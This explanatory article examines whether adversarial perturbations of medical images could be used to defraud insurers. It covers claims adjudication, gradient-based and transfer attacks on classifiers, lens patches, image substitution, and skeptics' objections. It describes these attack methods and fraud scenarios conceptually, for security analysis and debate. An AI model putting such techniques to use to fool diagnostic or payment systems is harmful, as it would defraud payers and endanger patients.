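# Insurance fraud and billing manipulation as attack scenarios for medical AI

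## How medical claims are decided and how images can mislead a classifier

Health insurers and public health programs pay for care largely based on what hospitals and clinicians report. Since 2018, some researchers have warned that as software does more of the checking, people with money at stake will learn to submit medical scans or photographs altered just enough to make an AI system approve a payment, an operation or a patient's place in a clinical trial. Judging this warning requires some knowledge of how medical bills are handled and of a weakness in image-recognition software.

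### From the examination to the payment

Most of the argument concerns the United States, and its standard example is the removal of a mole. In it, a patient with Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, shows a dermatologist a dark mole on their back. The dermatologist is the provider, a term for any hospital, clinic or clinician that delivers care and bills for it, and Medicare is the payer. Traditional Medicare is fee-for-service, meaning the provider earns a set amount for each service, so the dermatologist earns a fee for removing the mole that they would not earn for advising the patient to leave it alone.

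Medicare pays only for medically necessary care, which the statute defines as "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". Payers turn that phrase into lists of conditions for particular procedures. For Ohio and Kentucky, the list for moles is in *Removal of Benign Skin Lesions* (2023) from CGS Administrators, a private company that processes Medicare claims in those states under contract. CGS treats removing a harmless mole to improve appearance as cosmetic, and the patient pays. It accepts the removal as necessary if the medical record documents at least one of a set of conditions, including bleeding, pain, intense itching and recent enlargement. One condition that depends on appearance is doubt about the diagnosis, particularly where the look of the mole makes cancer a realistic possibility. In that case, CGS expects the record to include a tissue diagnosis,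 meaning a laboratory's finding on the mole itself. The removal is still covered if the finding is benign, because the doubt before the operation was the reason for coverage.

The dermatologist or a billing clerk then translates the visit into codes. One code describes the service. For removing a benign growth on the trunk, arms or legs, there are six excision codes, for sizes from half a centimeter or less to more than four centimeters. Another code gives the diagnosis. Under CGS Administrators' *Billing and Coding* (2023), the code for an ordinary mole supports payment only alongside a second code for a complication, while the code for a skin growth "of uncertain behavior" can support it alone. Neither guarantees payment if the medical record does not support the code. Billing for a costlier service or a more serious diagnosis than the facts support is called upcoding.

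The payer receives a short electronic record called a claim. It lists the patient, the provider, the date, the service and the reason for it, mostly in standard codes, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Private insurers use the same basic format, which does not include a photograph of the mole.

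The contractor's software checks the claim in three stages. It first confirms that the patient is enrolled and that the basic information is complete. It then looks for duplicates of earlier claims and, where the service needs advance approval, for an authorization number. Exact duplicates fail automatically, and staff may review near matches. The third stage applies the rules on coverage and payment. These include more than 4.5 million checks for services that providers should not bill together or in the quantity claimed, such as trimming thirteen toenails. At this stage the software can also compare the diagnosis code with the coverage conditions for moles. If the claim passes all three stages and needs no further investigation, the contractor must pay within 30 days of receiving it or owe the provider interest.

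Adjudication is the payer's decision to pay, reduce or deny a claim. In auto-adjudication, software makes that decision and no person reviews the individual claim. The volume of claims leaves little alternative. According to MedPAC, Medicare's contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023 and paid out about $431.5 billion, or less than $400 a claim. Reviewers rarely opened the medical record behind a claim in 2012, when federal auditors counted about 1.4 million reviews that might have involved a request for records, against more than a billion claims, according to AAPC, an association of medical coders. Claims processing was therefore heavily automated well before anyone worried about image classifiers, but this automation is bookkeeping, in which software compares codes with other codes.

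### Where an image comes in

When a contractor does review a mole removal, it asks the provider for documents. Noridian's *Lesion Destruction Documentation Requirements* (2025), from another Medicare contractor, lists progress notes, the operative report, the number and location of the growths, and a description of symptoms and characteristics. Photographs are not on the list, though Noridian does not present it as complete. Other health plans also rely on the clinician's written records. MetroPlusHealth's *Removal of Benign Skin Lesions* (2025), from a New York plan, calls for clinical notes that establish the necessity of the removal, and OHSU Health Services' *Treatment or Removal of Benign Skin Lesions* (2024) calls for a written description of each growth. Relying on written records is a little odd, because many of the criteria are visual. Aetna's *Benign Skin Lesion Removal* includes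 uneven color, a diameter above six millimeters and change over time, which a photograph or series of photographs could show.

Eyelid surgery can correct sagging upper lids that block a person's vision, but it can also be purely cosmetic. CGS Administrators' *Blepharoplasty* (2026) therefore requires photographs from before the operation, along with the results of a visual field test. CGS sees them before the surgery because the operation needs prior authorization, which is a payer's approval of a treatment before the provider gives it. *Prior Authorization for Certain Hospital Outpatient Department (OPD) Services* explains that CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has required this approval since July 2020 for eyelid surgery, botulinum toxin injections and certain other hospital outpatient services, to limit unnecessary growth in their volume.

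Private insurers use prior authorization much more heavily than traditional Medicare does. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organization, reports that Medicare Advantage plans denied 4.1 million requests in whole or part in 2024. These plans are the private alternative that now covers more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. The denials were nearly 8 percent of the total, which implies more than 50 million requests. The same report shows that traditional Medicare denied about 143,000, or 23 percent, which implies roughly 620,000 requests. Practice also varies by procedure. For example, Point32Health's *Removal of Benign Skin Lesions* (2024) requires no prior authorization for removing a benign mole.

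Providers can also send images to the payer after treatment, as attachments to a claim. They have traditionally sent attachments by fax or mail, but in March 2026 the government adopted the first national standards for sending them electronically. CMS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026) lists X-rays and other imaging among the covered material. Providers and payers have until May 2028 to comply. The standards do not cover prior authorization, the process in which the eyelid photographs are submitted, and they do not require payers to request images or use software to interpret them. They do make it easier for a payer to use a classifier, because an electronic image file can be passed straight to one, which was difficult with a fax.

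### Denial, appeal and audit

A patient or provider can contest a denial. In traditional Medicare, the contractor itself hears the first appeal. A privately insured patient appeals to the insurer and may then be able to go to an independent reviewer. On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, KFF found that insurers denied 19 percent of in-network claims in 2024, about 85 million of them. Patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of those denials, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials that were appealed. Medical necessity, where an image would be most directly relevant, made up only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave for denials. Administrative faults made up 25 percent and an unexplained "other" category made up 36 percent, so the true share of clinical disputes could be higher.

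Payment is not final either, because Medicare's contractors review some claims after paying them. Other firms carry out targeted audits, and a third group investigates suspicious billing and refers cases to law enforcement. MedPAC reports an official estimate that 6.55 percent of traditional Medicare payments in fiscal year 2025, a total of $28.8 billion, were improper. Most of the errors came from insufficient documentation, and improper payments are not necessarily fraudulent.

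If Medicare pays to remove a mole, the dermatologist earns the fee and the patient avoids most or all of the bill. If the removal counts as cosmetic, Medicare saves the money and the patient, whom the dermatologist should have warned beforehand, has to pay. A private insurer also saves money when it denies a claim. The dermatologist and a patient who wants a harmless mole removed for cosmetic reasons can therefore both benefit from a record that makes the mole sound suspicious. A wrong refusal is much more serious for a patient with melanoma, because it puts their health at risk as well as their money.

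### How a small change misleads a classifier

Suppose a payer stopped relying on the dermatologist's diagnosis and required a photograph of every mole. It might run each photograph through a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories and attaches a probability to each, and pay for the excision only if the result was melanoma. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, describes this hypothetical arrangement and uses a real image to show how it could fail.

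In one example, researchers started with a magnified photograph of a benign mole, which their classifier labeled benign with more than 99 percent confidence. They added a faint pattern that resembles television static. The picture looked the same to a human eye, but the classifier now labeled it malignant with 100 percent confidence.

The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately shaped to make a model give the output they want. The added pattern is a perturbation, a small computed change to an image that alters the model's output and is usually invisible to people. The pattern looks random, but Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that it has almost no chance of arising by accident, so the ordinary graininess of a camera does not cause the same error. A classifier can therefore do very well on ordinary photographs and still be open to this kind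 of manipulation, and a payer that tested only its accuracy would not discover the weakness.

The method comes from an earlier preprint by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), which attacked classifiers for skin photographs, chest X-rays and images of the retina. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the loss, a score for how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The attacker uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the model away from the correct answer, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, brings any that have passed a preset limit back within it, and repeats. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 rounds. Each pixel changes only a little, but the changes add up because they all push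 the answer the same way. If the only possible answers are "benign" and "malignant", pushing the model away from "benign" pushes it toward "malignant".

That calculation requires the model's internal numbers. An attack made with full access to the target model is called a white-box attack. A dermatologist who sends pictures to an insurer would presumably lack that access and would have to attempt an attack without it, called a black-box attack. A common method is to prepare the image on a surrogate model, which the attacker controls, and then submit it to the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. An attack prepared on one model is said to transfer if it works against another. In their black-box tests, Finlayson and colleagues used a surrogate that they had trained independently but with the same architecture as the target, and many of the altered images transferred. An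 outsider who could only guess at the insurer's architecture would be at a disadvantage.

### Other ways to falsify an image

Ordinary photo editing changes what a picture appears to show. Someone might darken a mole or roughen its border so that it looks more alarming to both people and classifiers. Finlayson and colleagues tried a crude version of this as a comparison, pasting in a patch from the images that the model rated most strongly as the diagnosis they wanted. It misled the models far less than a patch they had computed for the purpose. Adversarial examples can be visible, as the computed patches plainly were. They can also be made without retouching. Finlayson and colleagues point out in the *Science* article that rotating an image to a carefully chosen angle can be enough, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

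Image substitution means submitting a real, unaltered image of another patient, body part or date as if it were the right one. In the *Science* article's mole scenario, dishonest providers first submit pictures of other people's moles, and turn to perturbations only once insurers begin checking that the picture belongs to the patient. A wholly generated image shows a mole that never existed. Investigators cannot trace it to a real person, but it also lacks the marks of the patient's own skin.

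These techniques differ most in whom they can deceive. An edited, substituted or generated image may deceive a human reviewer as well as a program. A human reviewer shown a perturbed image still sees the same benign mole, so perturbation is useful only where a program classifies the image and its output affects payment. Its advantage there is that the image still comes from the right patient and looks unaltered to anyone who checks it.

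Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care. But they argued that medicine was a plausible place for the first ones to appear, because large sums were at stake and insurers increasingly used images and text as proof. Skeptics answer that image-reading software rarely decides a claim, and that a provider who wants to cheat has easier ways to do it.

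## The argument that payment decisions give people a reason to manipulate images

By 2018 researchers had fooled many kinds of classifiers but had hardly considered medicine as a target. Finlayson and colleagues tried to fill that gap in a preprint and a later *Science* article, which describe who in American health care would want a classifier to give a wrong answer and what that person would gain. Their argument depends less on their experiments than on how the country pays for care.

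### The four premises

The argument starts with how much money depends on diagnoses. The preprint by Finlayson and colleagues cites US health spending of $3.3 trillion in 2016, or 17.8 percent of GDP, and CMS has since reported $5.3 trillion for 2024, or 18 percent. The amount a payer owes for a patient often depends on the diagnosis code, so a change from "benign" to "malignant" can turn an unpaid service into a paid one. But national spending is a poor measure of a dishonest provider's incentive, which would depend on how much one altered image brings in and how often the provider could repeat the fraud. Traditional Medicare pays less than $400 on an average claim, so the provider would need either an expensive procedure or many altered images.

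Finlayson and colleagues then point out, correctly, that fraud is already common, but the preprint's figure of as much as $272 billion in 2011 is shaky. It matches the top of the range in Berwick and Hackbarth's 2012 analysis of waste in American health care, which put fraud and abuse at between $82 billion and $272 billion. That category includes the cost of inspections and rules that honest providers put up with because of dishonest ones, so the amount stolen would be smaller.

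Prosecutions give firmer evidence. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against 455 people over more than $6.5 billion in alleged false claims, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026). *Exploring unnecessary invasive procedures in the United States* is closer to the mole example. It examined 79 cases from 2008 to 2016 in which doctors performed procedures that patients did not need. Prosecutors had pursued financial fraud in 83.5 percent of the cases, and in just over half of the cases, the procedures continued for five years or more. The study covers only cases that came to light, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is, but it shows that some doctors will perform unnecessary procedures for money and continue for years.

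The premise that payers will ask algorithms to confirm diagnoses was a forecast. Insurers already demanded particular tests as proof of a diagnosis, and they already used software to look for unjustified codes. Finlayson and colleagues thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would combine the two. They could also point to April 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of the first image-reading software that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's input. But permission to sell a diagnostic tool to clinics does not show that insurers will make payment depend on one.

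By 2019 this was no longer only a forecast. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that many insurers "are beginning to require" images and text as proof that claims are valid. They gave no source for this and named no insurer that ran such images through a classifier. This matters because a perturbation is useless unless the classifier's output affects the payment.

The remaining premise is that the person who submits the image wants a different answer from the person who runs the model. Samuel Finlayson, the lead author, told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that there is room for "funny business" once the sender of the data and the owner of the system have different goals. When a hospital uses a classifier to help its own radiologists find tumors, the radiologists want the right answer and gain nothing by fooling it. If an insurer runs the same classifier on the hospital's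 scans to decide what to pay, the hospital may earn more from one answer while the insurer saves money on the other. This conflict already existed in billing in 2018, but it applied to image classifiers only if insurers adopted them.

The same premise explains why Finlayson and colleagues wrote about fraud rather than sabotage. Finlayson worried that people who already misrepresent their billing in small ways would manipulate images too. He told Axios that he was not worried about a malicious doctor manipulating cancer diagnoses, since there are "way more effective ways to kill a person".

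### What a provider could gain

The most developed scenario involves mole removal. A dermatologist who can alter photographs so that the insurer's classifier always returns "malignant" earns an extra excision fee for every harmless mole removed.

The preprint bases this character on a real person, a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison for performing thousands of unnecessary procedures. Finlayson and colleagues do not name him, but the details fit Michael Rosin of Sarasota, who was sentenced in July 2006, so the case was not recent in 2018. *United States v. Michael A. Rosin* (2008), the Eleventh Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction on appeal, describes the scheme. Rosin specialized in Mohs surgery, in which the surgeon removes a thin layer of skin, checks it under a microscope and repeats until no cancer remains. Medicare paid more for Mohs surgery than for other ways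 of removing skin cancer, and it paid extra for each additional stage.

Between 1998 and 2005 Rosin took 5,980 biopsies and reported cancer in 99.43 percent of them. He billed Medicare for 4,118 Mohs operations and went to four stages in nearly 99 percent of them, although one or two are often enough. Former employees testified that they had replaced the skin on one slide with gum and on another with styrofoam, and that Rosin had diagnosed cancer from both. He denied reviewing any such slides and attacked the employees' credibility. The jury convicted him on all 70 counts, and the court ordered him to pay about $3.7 million in restitution.

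The case is very strong evidence of motive but less direct evidence about images. Rosin read his own slides, so he had no need to alter them. If the employees told the truth, he diagnosed cancer in chewing gum. If an insurer had used a classifier, the diagnosis would no longer have been his to make. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a dermatologist in his position would then add noise to the images and could continue the fraud "in perpetuity". The phrase is too strong, because Rosin's office manager exposed him through a whistleblower lawsuit, and a cancer rate of 99 percent would look just as odd if a classifier had produced it.

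The chest X-ray scenario is slightly different because the provider profits from the procedures that follow the image. Doctors use X-rays to screen for dozens of diseases, and a positive result often justifies a biopsy, a CT or MRI scan, or surgery, all of which pay better than the X-ray. The attacker is a provider who perturbs a normal X-ray so that the insurer's classifier reports disease, then collects the fee for the next procedure. Finlayson and colleagues say only that many such schemes would resemble the one with the mole, and they do not work through a particular procedure or payment rule. The scheme would presumably suit a hospital that both takes the X-ray and performs the follow-up, since an independent radiologist who sends the patient elsewhere would not receive the later fee.

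In the ophthalmology scenario, an eye clinic photographs patients' retinas and sends the pictures to an outside company, whose software checks them for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The ophthalmologist sticks a small computed pattern on the camera lens, which makes the software classify every photograph as positive without anyone editing a file. One pattern can work for all patients because the attacker computes it using many images, positions and angles, until it pushes almost any picture toward the chosen answer.

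Finlayson and colleagues do not say what the gain would be, but it would presumably be payment for whatever treatment a positive result would justify. The method is attractive because the manipulation happens before the camera creates a file, so a later check for changes to the file would find nothing. But the patch would be visible in the photographs, and a clinic where every patient tests positive would invite questions. Finlayson and colleagues tested their patches by pasting them into image files and did not try one on a lens, where it might well come out blurred.

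### Insurers and patients as attackers

Payers can also benefit from wrong results, in their case false negatives. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a government rule that requires insurers to cover a vitrectomy, an operation to remove the gel inside the eye, for any patient in whom a deep learning system has confirmed diabetic retinopathy. The insurer cannot change the rule, but if it handles the retinal photographs before they reach the classifier, it can add noise to the mildly positive ones so that they come out negative. The insurer then avoids paying for those operations, and patients who have the disease go without treatment.

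This scenario broadens the argument because the insurer does not own the classifier here. Both sides are supposed to trust the classifier as neutral, and anyone who handles the image before it gets there has an opportunity to cheat. The medical details are less convincing. The classifier in the preprint detects "referable" retinopathy, meaning disease at or above the second grade of severity, while surgeons generally keep vitrectomy for much more advanced cases, so patients with mildly positive images would seldom be candidates for the operation. A rule about a treatment used at an earlier stage of the disease would fix the example. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-disease software, retell the insurer and lens scenarios and call them "hypothetical but intriguing", which seems about right.

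Patients hardly appear as attackers in Finlayson and colleagues' work, but security researchers soon added them. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account. In its scenario, a person takes out disability or life insurance, fakes a car accident and complains that they can no longer work or sleep. During the medical investigation, they add a small brain hemorrhage or a spinal fracture to their own scan, then file a claim. The insurer has to decide whether the injury is real, and any payout goes to the patient in cash, not to a hospital as a fee. Mirsky and colleagues note that the payout can be very large and that nobody else risks physical harm.

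Unlike the mole scenario, this one does not require the insurer to use AI, so it does not depend on the forecast about payers and algorithms. Mirsky and colleagues' software adds a realistic, visible abnormality to a three-dimensional scan. In their lung cancer test, three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the scans to which the researchers had added it. However, the attacker must reach the scan inside the hospital's network before a radiologist reads it. The dermatologist in the mole scenario takes the photograph and has time to alter it, but an ordinary patient trying to alter a scan would have to break in or find an accomplice.

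Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) propose a similar fraud in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, in which a lesion on a brain MRI explains why the policyholder can no longer taste food. Their paper is about invisible perturbations, which fit this example badly because the insurer's doctor would see a healthy brain on the perturbed scan. The fraud would work only if the insurer accepted the software's result without having a doctor look at the scan.

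Levy and colleagues also describe a patient who gets treatment sooner by making a bone fracture or a herniated spinal disk look slightly larger than it is. Patients who needed care more then have to wait longer. This scenario doesn't require an insurer, so it would make as much sense in a public system with waiting lists as in the United States.

Other papers have added motives without much detail. *Medusa* (2025) concerns AI systems that look up reference material before writing a diagnostic report. In its scenario, an attacker could alter an X-ray so that the system retrieves the wrong material and writes a wrong report, then use the report as evidence of misdiagnosis to claim against the hospital or obtain a payout from public insurance. Li and Liu (2023), who attacked a classifier that looks for COVID-19 in CT scans, write that "dishonest individuals" might tamper with diagnoses, leading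 to insurance fraud, but they do not say what the claim would be for or who would decide it.

Technical papers now routinely open with this motive, and they have come to state it a little more firmly. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the economic incentives as "real" and gives the example of a model that wrongly scores a fraudulent claim as low risk. It also credits Finlayson and colleagues with work on genomics and clinical risk models, although their experiments covered only skin, chest and retinal images. The repetition shows that researchers find the incentive plausible, but not that anyone has acted on it.

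### Why fraudsters would move on to perturbations

A dermatologist who wants a "malignant" result could send in a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, which is easier than computing a perturbation. Finlayson and colleagues accept this, and respond by predicting how payers and fraudsters would react to each other.

In this prediction, substitution works at first. The classifier labels the photograph malignant because it shows a real melanoma, and the insurer pays. Eventually insurers notice the substitution and begin to check whether the images show the right patient. The preprint argues that this is possible because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each new image with earlier ones of the same patient. It could also search all the images it has ever received, which would expose a clinic that submits one person's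 melanoma under forty names. Human auditors might do some of this checking.

A perturbed photograph would pass these checks because it shows the right patient and the right mole, and the changes are too small to disturb the features that identify the person. Better identity checks would therefore make perturbation more attractive compared with the alternatives. This reasoning cleverly answers the obvious objection that swapping pictures is simpler, since it predicts that people would swap pictures first and turn to perturbation once checks made swapping harder.

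The general idea that fraud adapts to detection has good support. In one case from the Justice Department's June 2026 announcement, a California hospice owner allegedly enrolled patients who were not dying. Medicare's analysts watch the share of a hospice's patients who leave alive, since a high share suggests this kind of fraud. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, the owner allegedly paid a funeral home employee between $1,000 and $3,000 a person for details of people who had recently died. He then allegedly forged medical records and billed Medicare for a few days of hospice care for each of them, which would have lowered the share of patients recorded as leaving alive.

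If the allegations are true, the owner worked out which number the payer's software measured and tried to change it, much as Finlayson and colleagues would predict, but he used bribes and false paperwork. The case is good evidence that detection changes how people cheat, but weaker evidence that it drives them toward more technical methods.

The rest of the sequence was a forecast. Insurers would first have to require photographs and run them through classifiers. Providers would then have to substitute images often enough for insurers to notice, and insurers would have to build identity checks that worked. Finlayson and colleagues gave no example of these steps, apart from an unsourced remark that insurers were starting to ask for images. Even with the checks, an insurer would have nothing to compare with a new patient's first photograph, so a provider could keep substituting fresh images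 for new patients for some time before perturbation became the better choice.

### Why borderline images would be the best targets

An attacker can also choose which images to alter, and the choice affects the chance of getting caught. Suppose a dermatologist perturbs the photograph of a plainly harmless mole so that the classifier labels it melanoma, and the insurer pays. An auditor who opens the file months later may not know what happened, but will easily see that the diagnosis doesn't match the photograph.

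Finlayson and colleagues therefore expect a careful attacker to concentrate on doubtful cases. Specialists disagree about many medical images, and for some moles nobody can say from a photograph alone whether they are benign or cancerous. If the dermatologist alters only photographs of those moles, the auditor sees a mole that could well be malignant and has no grounds for saying the classifier was wrong. As Finlayson told Metz and Smith (2019) of the *New York Times*, ambiguity combined with competing financial interests lets important decisions "swing on very subtle bits of information".

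A doubtful image should also be easier to push over the classification threshold. If the classifier already gives a mole a 45 percent chance of being malignant, raising that to 51 percent takes less manipulation than starting from 1 percent. Yet according to the preprint, borderline cases are also where deep learning is likely to be most valuable. An insurer hardly needs software to identify an obvious melanoma, and the cases it would most want to give a classifier are the ones in which an attacker would be safest.

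Some of the alterations are unnecessary, because the classifier would have approved some of the doubtful moles anyway. If a dermatologist sees 200 such moles a year and the classifier would approve half of them from unaltered photographs, altering all 200 photographs yields 100 extra excisions, none of which looks wrong on its own. The preprint calls such an attack "nearly impossible to detect by human review", which is fair for a single image.

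The argument is less convincing for a whole practice. An insurer could notice that one dermatologist's doubtful moles are always classified as malignant, while other dermatologists' are classified that way half the time. The removed moles would also have laboratory results. A single benign result would not undo a payment, but someone could notice an unusually high share of benign results across a few hundred removals.

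Doubtful cases might also tempt doctors who do not think of themselves as cheating. In the *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that many attacks could come from a wish to provide good care, and they cite a survey from 2000 on how doctors deal with insurers' rules. According to a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), 39 percent of the 720 physicians surveyed said that in the past year they had at least "sometimes" misstated a patient's condition to help the patient. Twenty-eight percent had exaggerated a patient's illness to prevent an early discharge from the hospital, 24 percent had changed a billing diagnosis, and 10 percent had recorded signs or symptoms that the patient did not have to secure coverage. Physicians who did so were more likely to believe that good care requires "gaming the system".

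A dermatologist worried about a mole that the insurer's classifier has just called benign would be in much the same position as those physicians. Perturbing a photograph takes more effort than recording a false symptom in one sentence, because it requires software that few doctors have. Finlayson and colleagues thought modern software would make it fairly easy to turn their method into a product, so they did not expect this to be much of an obstacle.

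## The argument that these scenarios are far-fetched

"There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's center for AI in medicine and imaging, told Axios when the *Science* article came out in March 2019. He did not dispute that the attacks could work, but he doubted that someone who wanted an insurer's money would use them. He still wanted developers to test medical AI more rigorously before releasing it, including its protection against adversarial attacks.

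That is only one of the places where the mole scenario could break down. For it to happen, six conditions must hold together:

1. A model reads the image.
2. The model's output moves money without an effective human check.
3. The person who submits the image gains from a particular output.
4. That person can alter the image in a way that produces the output.
5. Altering the image is better than cheaper kinds of fraud.
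6. The result survives later review.

If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all six would hold about 26 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, the figure falls below 2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the same arithmetic would make almost any detailed story look unlikely. The conditions also need to hold for only one payer and one procedure, not all of American health care. Lungren assumes a financial motive, since easier frauds need one too, and disputes only that altering an image is a better way to commit fraud than the alternatives.

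### Cheaper ways to get the money

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had made a general version of Lungren's objection eight months earlier. It criticized the threat models used in research on defending image classifiers, meaning the assumptions about who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a randomly chosen image and could change it only very slightly. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, had helped to introduce that limit as a toy problem that was easy to score. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to obey it, and were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability".

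The argument is that a sensible criminal may have better options than the attacks that research papers use as examples. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, but could also knock the sign over. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera tickets gains little from a license plate that only software misreads, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the picture would probably work better. The example closest to an insurance claim is a check that a bank's software reads as a larger amount than is written on it. A teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the transaction, so ordinary forgery may be more appealing.

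The mole scenario is slightly more convincing than these, because the dermatologist has to start with a particular patient's mole once the insurer checks identity. But the change still doesn't have to be invisible, because the insurer never sees the unaltered photograph and can't compare the two. The dermatologist needs only a believable picture of the right mole, and a little eyebrow pencil around the border might produce one that both software and human reviewers would flag as worrying. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler change may be easier to deny and may go on working for longer, which is close to Finlayson and colleagues' own case for perturbation. How much invisibility helps therefore depends on how closely insurers look.

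*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) investigates what attackers do in practice. A gradient is the calculation that shows an attacker which way to change each pixel. A security company gave the researchers records from software that relies partly on appearance to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. Those 100 used old, simple tricks, such as altered company names (25 pages), blurred logos (23) and cropping (20). The researchers concluded that whoever made the pages was unlikely to have used gradients, but conceded that they could not be certain without asking the attackers.

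This is the skeptics' best evidence about real behavior, but the sample contained only pages that the software had classified with low confidence. A good perturbation makes a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Finlayson and colleagues' did with the benign mole, so a page altered that way would not have been in the sample. A dermatologist also has more reason than a phisher to avoid leaving crude evidence, because dermatologists submit every photograph under their own name, while a phisher can put up hundreds of crude pages anonymously and lose little when most of them fail.

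Apruzzese and colleagues argue more broadly that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, yet 27 percent of the 88 research papers the team reviewed did not mention economics. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expense lies in building a tool that can produce varied attacks without an obvious signature, not in computing an adversarial example. Finlayson and colleagues had expected such a tool to be fairly easy to make.

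AI has since made the programming cheaper. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, two of the three AI models tested wrote working attacks on clinical prediction software from a written specification in all 18 of their runs, for less than a dollar a run. They had a copy of the target model and worked with tables of patient data, which made their task much easier than attacking an insurer's image classifier from outside. Even so, a lack of programming skill is less of a barrier than it was in 2022. The same tools also make it cheaper to generate a fake image or write a false clinical note, so perturbation is not necessarily a better option than those methods now.

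### Whether a person would notice

Some researchers accept fraud as a motive but reject perturbation as the means. *Jekyll* (2021), which presents a method for making X-rays and retinal photographs show a disease, assumes that hospitals, doctors and insurers all have an incentive to cheat. But it treats invisible perturbations as ineffective because professionals still look at medical images.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, agree that an expert may easily catch a perturbed image, because the software's answer contradicts what the image shows. They used a generative model to insert cancerous tissue into mammograms or remove it. The altered images fooled diagnostic software in 69.1 percent of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists, asked whether each image was real, spotted between 29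 and 71 percent of the fakes. A reviewer with no reason to suspect forgery would probably spot fewer. A fraudster who expects both software and a specialist to examine an image would therefore do better to change what it visibly shows.

Both papers assume that a specialist looks at the image, which is normal in diagnosis but not in claims processing. An insurer might buy a classifier to avoid paying specialists to look. The objection is very strong where a doctor reads each image before payment, but weak where claims processing is fully automatic. A doctor's check would also protect less against the borderline images that Finlayson and colleagues expect attackers to choose.

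A perturbation may fail even if no specialist looks at it, because a classifier is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam. When a spammer posts a forbidden image, the image classifier matters only if the spammer gets past checks for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which check caught them.

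Claims systems also have layers of review. Even if a photograph fools the classifier, the payer's ordinary software could reject the claim as a duplicate or flag a dermatologist who removes far more moles than their colleagues. That pattern could also expose the scheme after payment, much as the teller in Gilmer and colleagues' example reverses the check.

### What the attacker would need to know

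Even with no one checking the classifier, a dermatologist would still have to work out which changes would fool it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against software that reads chest X-rays. They call access to a particular hospital's model and data "unrealistic", and found that only five of the papers had tested an attacker with less than full knowledge. One of the five was by Finlayson and colleagues, so this criticism applies less to their work than to most of the field.

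*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, based on a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, reaches a similar conclusion about AI security in general. It describes research as "often too generous with the attacker" because researchers assume access to information that real attackers rarely have. But it also found that the threat models behind the six most studied attacks all apply in practice. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers overstate how easy these attacks are than that the attacks cannot happen.

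Recent papers on attacking medical AI concede some of this argument. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) acknowledges that it mostly simulated attackers with full knowledge and that real ones often face more constraints. It adds that an outsider's job is easier because attacks can transfer between models and open-source architectures are available. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) limits the threat to attackers who can access the image, or the systems that handle it, before the software reads it. It presents its attack mainly as a way to find weaknesses before they appear in hospitals. A dermatologist who takes the photograph already has access to the image, but still lacks the insurer's model.

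Researchers outside medicine still cite the stronger form of the objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' point that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

### Insurance fraud as a stock motive

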